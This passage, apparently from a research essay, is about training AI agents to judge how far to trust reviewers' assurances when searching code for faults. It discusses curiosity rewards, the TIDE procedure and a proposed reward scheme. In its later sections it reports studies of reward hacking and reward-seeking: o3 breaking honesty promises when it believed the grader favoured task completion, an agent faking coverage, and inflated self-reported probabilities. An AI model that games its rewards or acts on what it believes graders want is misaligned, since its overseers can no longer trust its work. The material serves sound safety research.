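An agent rewarded for surprise could rerun the test forever and collect one bit of reward each time, like the early curiosity-driven machines that watched television noise. The other measures avoid this problem but are harder to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues report that WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings, did best when rewarded for prediction error. They report that a version rewarded for learning progress did worse because learning progress was difficult to estimate.

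AutoDiscovery, another system they describe, uses a form of information gain. It asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, then directs its search towards hypotheses that produce large changes. If q is the probability beforehand and p the probability afterwards, the standard measure of the change is:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

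If the agent starts with a 10% belief that the retry code is faulty and ends with 95%, the change is worth 2.9 bits. If it finds nothing and ends with 2%, the change is worth 0.07 bits. Using this measure as a training reward would be risky because the agent supplies both probabilities. It could raise the reward for the first result from 2.9 to 6.0 bits by reporting a starting belief of 1% instead of 10%.

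Some rewards labelled as curiosity measure the wrong thing. One method gives a bonus for responses the model itself considers improbable. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus tracks how varied the model's output is, not whether the model is discovering anything about its surroundings. For example, a reviewer could earn the bonus by wording its release note strangely.

Even a good measure of learning doesn't capture whether the new knowledge matters. If the reward is 1 for the double charge and 0.01 for each bit of information, an agent can earn as much by learning a hundred one-bit facts about test data. Amayuelas and colleagues regard the balance between curiosity and the agent's actual job as an open problem. They cite Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy to choose whatever would most improve the predictions of a model that learns in context. This worked only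 when actions didn't change the environment. Reading files doesn't change it, but sending test payments might.

### Changing the procedure instead of the model

A developer can also change the steps a model follows without changing the model itself. *TIDE* (2026) does this for material that contains several unstated problems. A model asked to list every problem in one pass tends to report the obvious ones and stop. In *TIDE*, the model reports a few problems per round and sees its earlier findings before each new round. The process ends when the model finds nothing in a round or reaches the limit, which is ten rounds for office workspaces and three for software repositories.

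The model also receives templates drawn from problems people had already solved. Each template names a kind of problem and lists, in order, the signs to look for. One template, for example, covers an approaching deadline when two copies of a source document disagree. Its steps are to find the document that is due, look for conflicting copies of its source, and identify who can say which copy is correct.

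The 30 test workspaces extend Pasternak and colleagues' data and contain four to six problems each. The 20 repository tests use real bugs that were in the code at the same time. The table shows GPT-5 mini's average score, out of 100, for identifying the problems.

| Procedure | Workspaces | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 47.9 | 11.2 |
| Several independent passes | 27.2 | 10.2 |
| Repeated rounds without templates | 65.9 | 10.6 |
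| Repeated rounds with templates | 67.6 | 17.3 |

Repeated rounds produced nearly all of the improvement in workspaces, while templates produced all of it in repositories. This may be because office problems are easy to recognise if the model keeps looking, whereas a bug is hard to recognise without knowing its usual form. Templates from one program could also help in another. For example, one from the mathematics library SymPy helped the model find a similar bug in mlxtend, a machine-learning library.

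Independent passes did badly because they kept returning to the same obvious problems. Even when each pass was told to look for things the others would miss, the workspace score was 33.6, below that of a single pass. *TIDE* cost about 44 cents per workspace, the same as ten independent passes and nine times as much as one. The other three models also scored higher with *TIDE* than with one pass, although not every difference was statistically significant.

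These results don't show that *TIDE* improves the choice of where to look, because the model had all the material in its context from the start. Every test case contained at least two problems, and the main scores didn't count reported problems that matched no real one. In a repository with no problems, repeatedly asking the model for more might produce false alarms.

Before training an agent, a developer could try giving it a template for checking a reviewer's assurance that code is safe to ship. The template would direct the agent to find the assurance, look up which files and version the reviewer read, and compare them with the version about to ship. In the payments case, this comparison would show that Mei had checked an older version of the retry code.

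### A training scheme for all-clears

Neither InForage nor *TIDE* included false assurances. The scheme below for teaching an agent how much to trust assurances is a proposal, and its numbers are hypothetical.

The trainer builds many workspaces in matched versions like those of the payments test, with reliable, uninformative and false assurances, and with the fault in the cleared file, in another file or nowhere. Each attempt earns:

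reward = value of a reported fault − cost of the search − penalty for false reports

Suppose again that half of all retry files are faulty before anyone reviews them. After Mei's all-clear, the chance of a fault is 17%, and after Dana's it is 49%. A careful check by the agent catches a fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If finding a fault earns a reward of 1, the expected reward for checking a file is 0.8 times the chance of a fault, minus the penalty for checking. Skipping the file earns nothing.

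| Cost of a check | Expected reward after Mei's all-clear | Expected reward after Dana's all-clear | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.09 | +0.34 | Check both files, trusting no one |
| 0.25 | −0.11 | +0.14 | Skip the file Mei cleared, check the one Dana cleared |
| 0.50 | −0.36 | −0.11 | Skip both files, trusting everyone |

A search penalty teaches the agent to tell Mei from Dana only if it is between about 0.14 and 0.39. The trainer should set the penalty equal to the reward the agent could expect from the same effort elsewhere. For example, if checking the currency file has a 25% chance of finding a fault, an agent that checks the retry file instead gives up an expected reward of 0.25. An agent with a fixed budget and other places to search already loses this reward, so it needs no explicit penalty. The penalty is necessary when the agent can stop early, because otherwise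 searching a repository with no faults wouldn't reduce its reward.

Including sound repositories in training matters as much as the penalty for each check. If every retry file in training were faulty, the reward for a check would be 0.8 minus the penalty, no matter who had cleared the file. With any penalty below 0.8, the agent would learn to ignore whether Mei had cleared it.

The share of faulty files in training also has to resemble the share in real work, or the agent has to be able to adjust to the difference. If only 5% of retry files were faulty before review, the chance of a fault would be about 1% after Mei's all-clear and 5% after Dana's. An agent trained on workspaces where half the files are faulty would search far too much. The trainer could vary the share between workspaces and include each project's fault record, so that the agent learns to take that record into account.

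False claims that someone checked a file require a separate calculation, because the agent has to spend effort to expose them. Suppose 30% of the statements that Mei checked the code are false, and checking the retry file lowers the agent's reward by 0.25. An agent that can't tell which statements are false should skip the file and get zero. An agent that reads the review history can check the file only when Mei didn't review it, which gains 0.15 on average after that deduction. Reading the history therefore adds an average of 0.045 per task. If only 10% of the statements were false, it would add 0.015. With a flat penalty of 0.02 for every tool call, training would encourage the agent to read the history in the first case and discourage it in the second.

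The training method can favour the wrong choice even when the penalty for checking is right. GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same task and, in its original form, divides the differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. This enlarges small differences more than large ones. Suppose half of the attempts check the file Dana cleared, with a penalty of 0.25. In a sound workspace, checking earns 0.25 less than skipping, which GRPO scales to a gap of 2.0. In a faulty workspace, checking earns 0.55 more on average, which GRPO scales to only 1.4. Since about half of the files Dana clears are faulty, training would push the agent towards skipping them, although checking earns more on average. The trainer can avoid this by leaving out the division.

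### What the agent may learn instead

A reward for coverage can teach an agent to open files without reading them. One OverclaimBench agent compiled modules it hadn't opened even without such a reward, and a coverage reward would reinforce that behavior. Counting coverage more strictly and limiting how much text the tools return both help, but neither shows that the model used the text, so it is safer to keep the reward for coverage well below the reward for a correct report.

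Training can also strengthen habits that the trainer never meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulation. The researchers kept the reward fixed and varied how closely an unrewarded trait correlated with good actions. The Price equation from evolutionary biology accurately predicted the trait's spread. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each attempt's probability. For example, suppose half of all attempts show distrust of owners. If training makes those attempts 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely, the share showing distrust rises to 55%.

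In the all-clear scheme, this could happen if nearly every unreliable reviewer owned the file they reviewed. The agent could then earn a high reward by distrusting owners, without ever reading the review history. The trainer should therefore include careful owners and careless independent reviewers, and change the names and wording between workspaces.

A more serious possibility is that the agent learns to do what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a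 promise to be honest.

They repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its tests had a similar effect. The trained version shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

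The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive.

An agent trained on all-clears could learn that its grader rewards contradicting authorities. It would search well in training, then go back to trusting everyone at a company where it expected to be graded well for quick approvals. A tester could check for this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that graders reward thorough reviews, and the other that they reward short ones. If the two copies then searched the payments repository very differently for the same customer request, the agent would be guided more by what it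 believes graders reward than by what the task needs.

Varied training is the obvious remedy for narrow habits, and Engländer and colleagues found that broad training preserved more curiosity than narrow training. But it may also encourage agents to focus on the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

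An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates split evenly among its environments. A skill useful in only one environment gets 100 updates if there are ten environments, but only two if there are 500. A strategy that transfers fully between environments benefits from all 1,000 in both cases. In the model, if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, it wins out as variety grows. The post describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the model do the task while thinking about the grader.

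The argument also applies to useful general strategies. Checking a reviewer's assurance against the record of what they read would help with code, accounts and laboratory data, so varied training should strengthen that habit too. But whenever the grader is right, the agent gets as much reward for anticipating the grader as for weighing the evidence. Training on more varied tasks won't favor one over the other unless some of the tasks reward them differently.

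### Checking whether the skill transfers

High scores on new examples of the same test are weak evidence of a general skill. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A trainer could similarly have a model advise a human auditor on how much to trust various assurances, then test how the model divides its own search.

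Several checks from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) would suit search training. In that study, AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits lasting many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over.

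Training that improves one model doesn't always improve others as much. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. Training GPT-OSS-20B improved its behaviour in subjects the training hadn't covered, but the results for other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. A method that works on one model may therefore need different data for another.

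For all-clears, each transfer test should remove something the agent could have relied on during training:

| What changes | Example | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | Supplier invoices instead of code | The agent has learned that retry files are often faulty |
| The kind of authority | A scanner, a safety certificate or another AI agent's report | The agent has learned which job titles to distrust |
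| The announcement | A defect in routine work, with no mention of any check | The agent searches carefully only when a request contains an assurance |

The tester should measure how strongly the agent distinguishes reliable assurances from unreliable ones, as well as how many defects it finds. Suppose that before training the agent opens 60% of cleared files, regardless of who cleared them. After training, it opens 20% of the files cleared by reliable reviewers and 85% of those cleared by unreliable ones, a gap of 65 points. If the corresponding figures for invoices are 80% and 85%, the agent finds more defects there than before because it trusts all reviewers less and opens more invoices, but almost none of its ability to judge assurances has transferred.

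Training a comparison agent for just as long on ordinary tasks would show how much of any improvement comes from extra practice with the tools. The tester should also keep at least one domain and one kind of authority out of all trial runs. If the trainer adjusts the scheme after every transfer test, those tests gradually become part of the training.

Unannounced defects are the hardest to arrange, because the agent should encounter them during ordinary work. With the owner's permission, a tester could add a defect to a copy of a real repository just before the agent begins a routine job, such as writing a release note. The defect should be a kind that never appeared in training, such as a report that leaves out one day's payments without an error message. Planted defects should also be rare, because an agent that encounters one in every job will learn to expect them.
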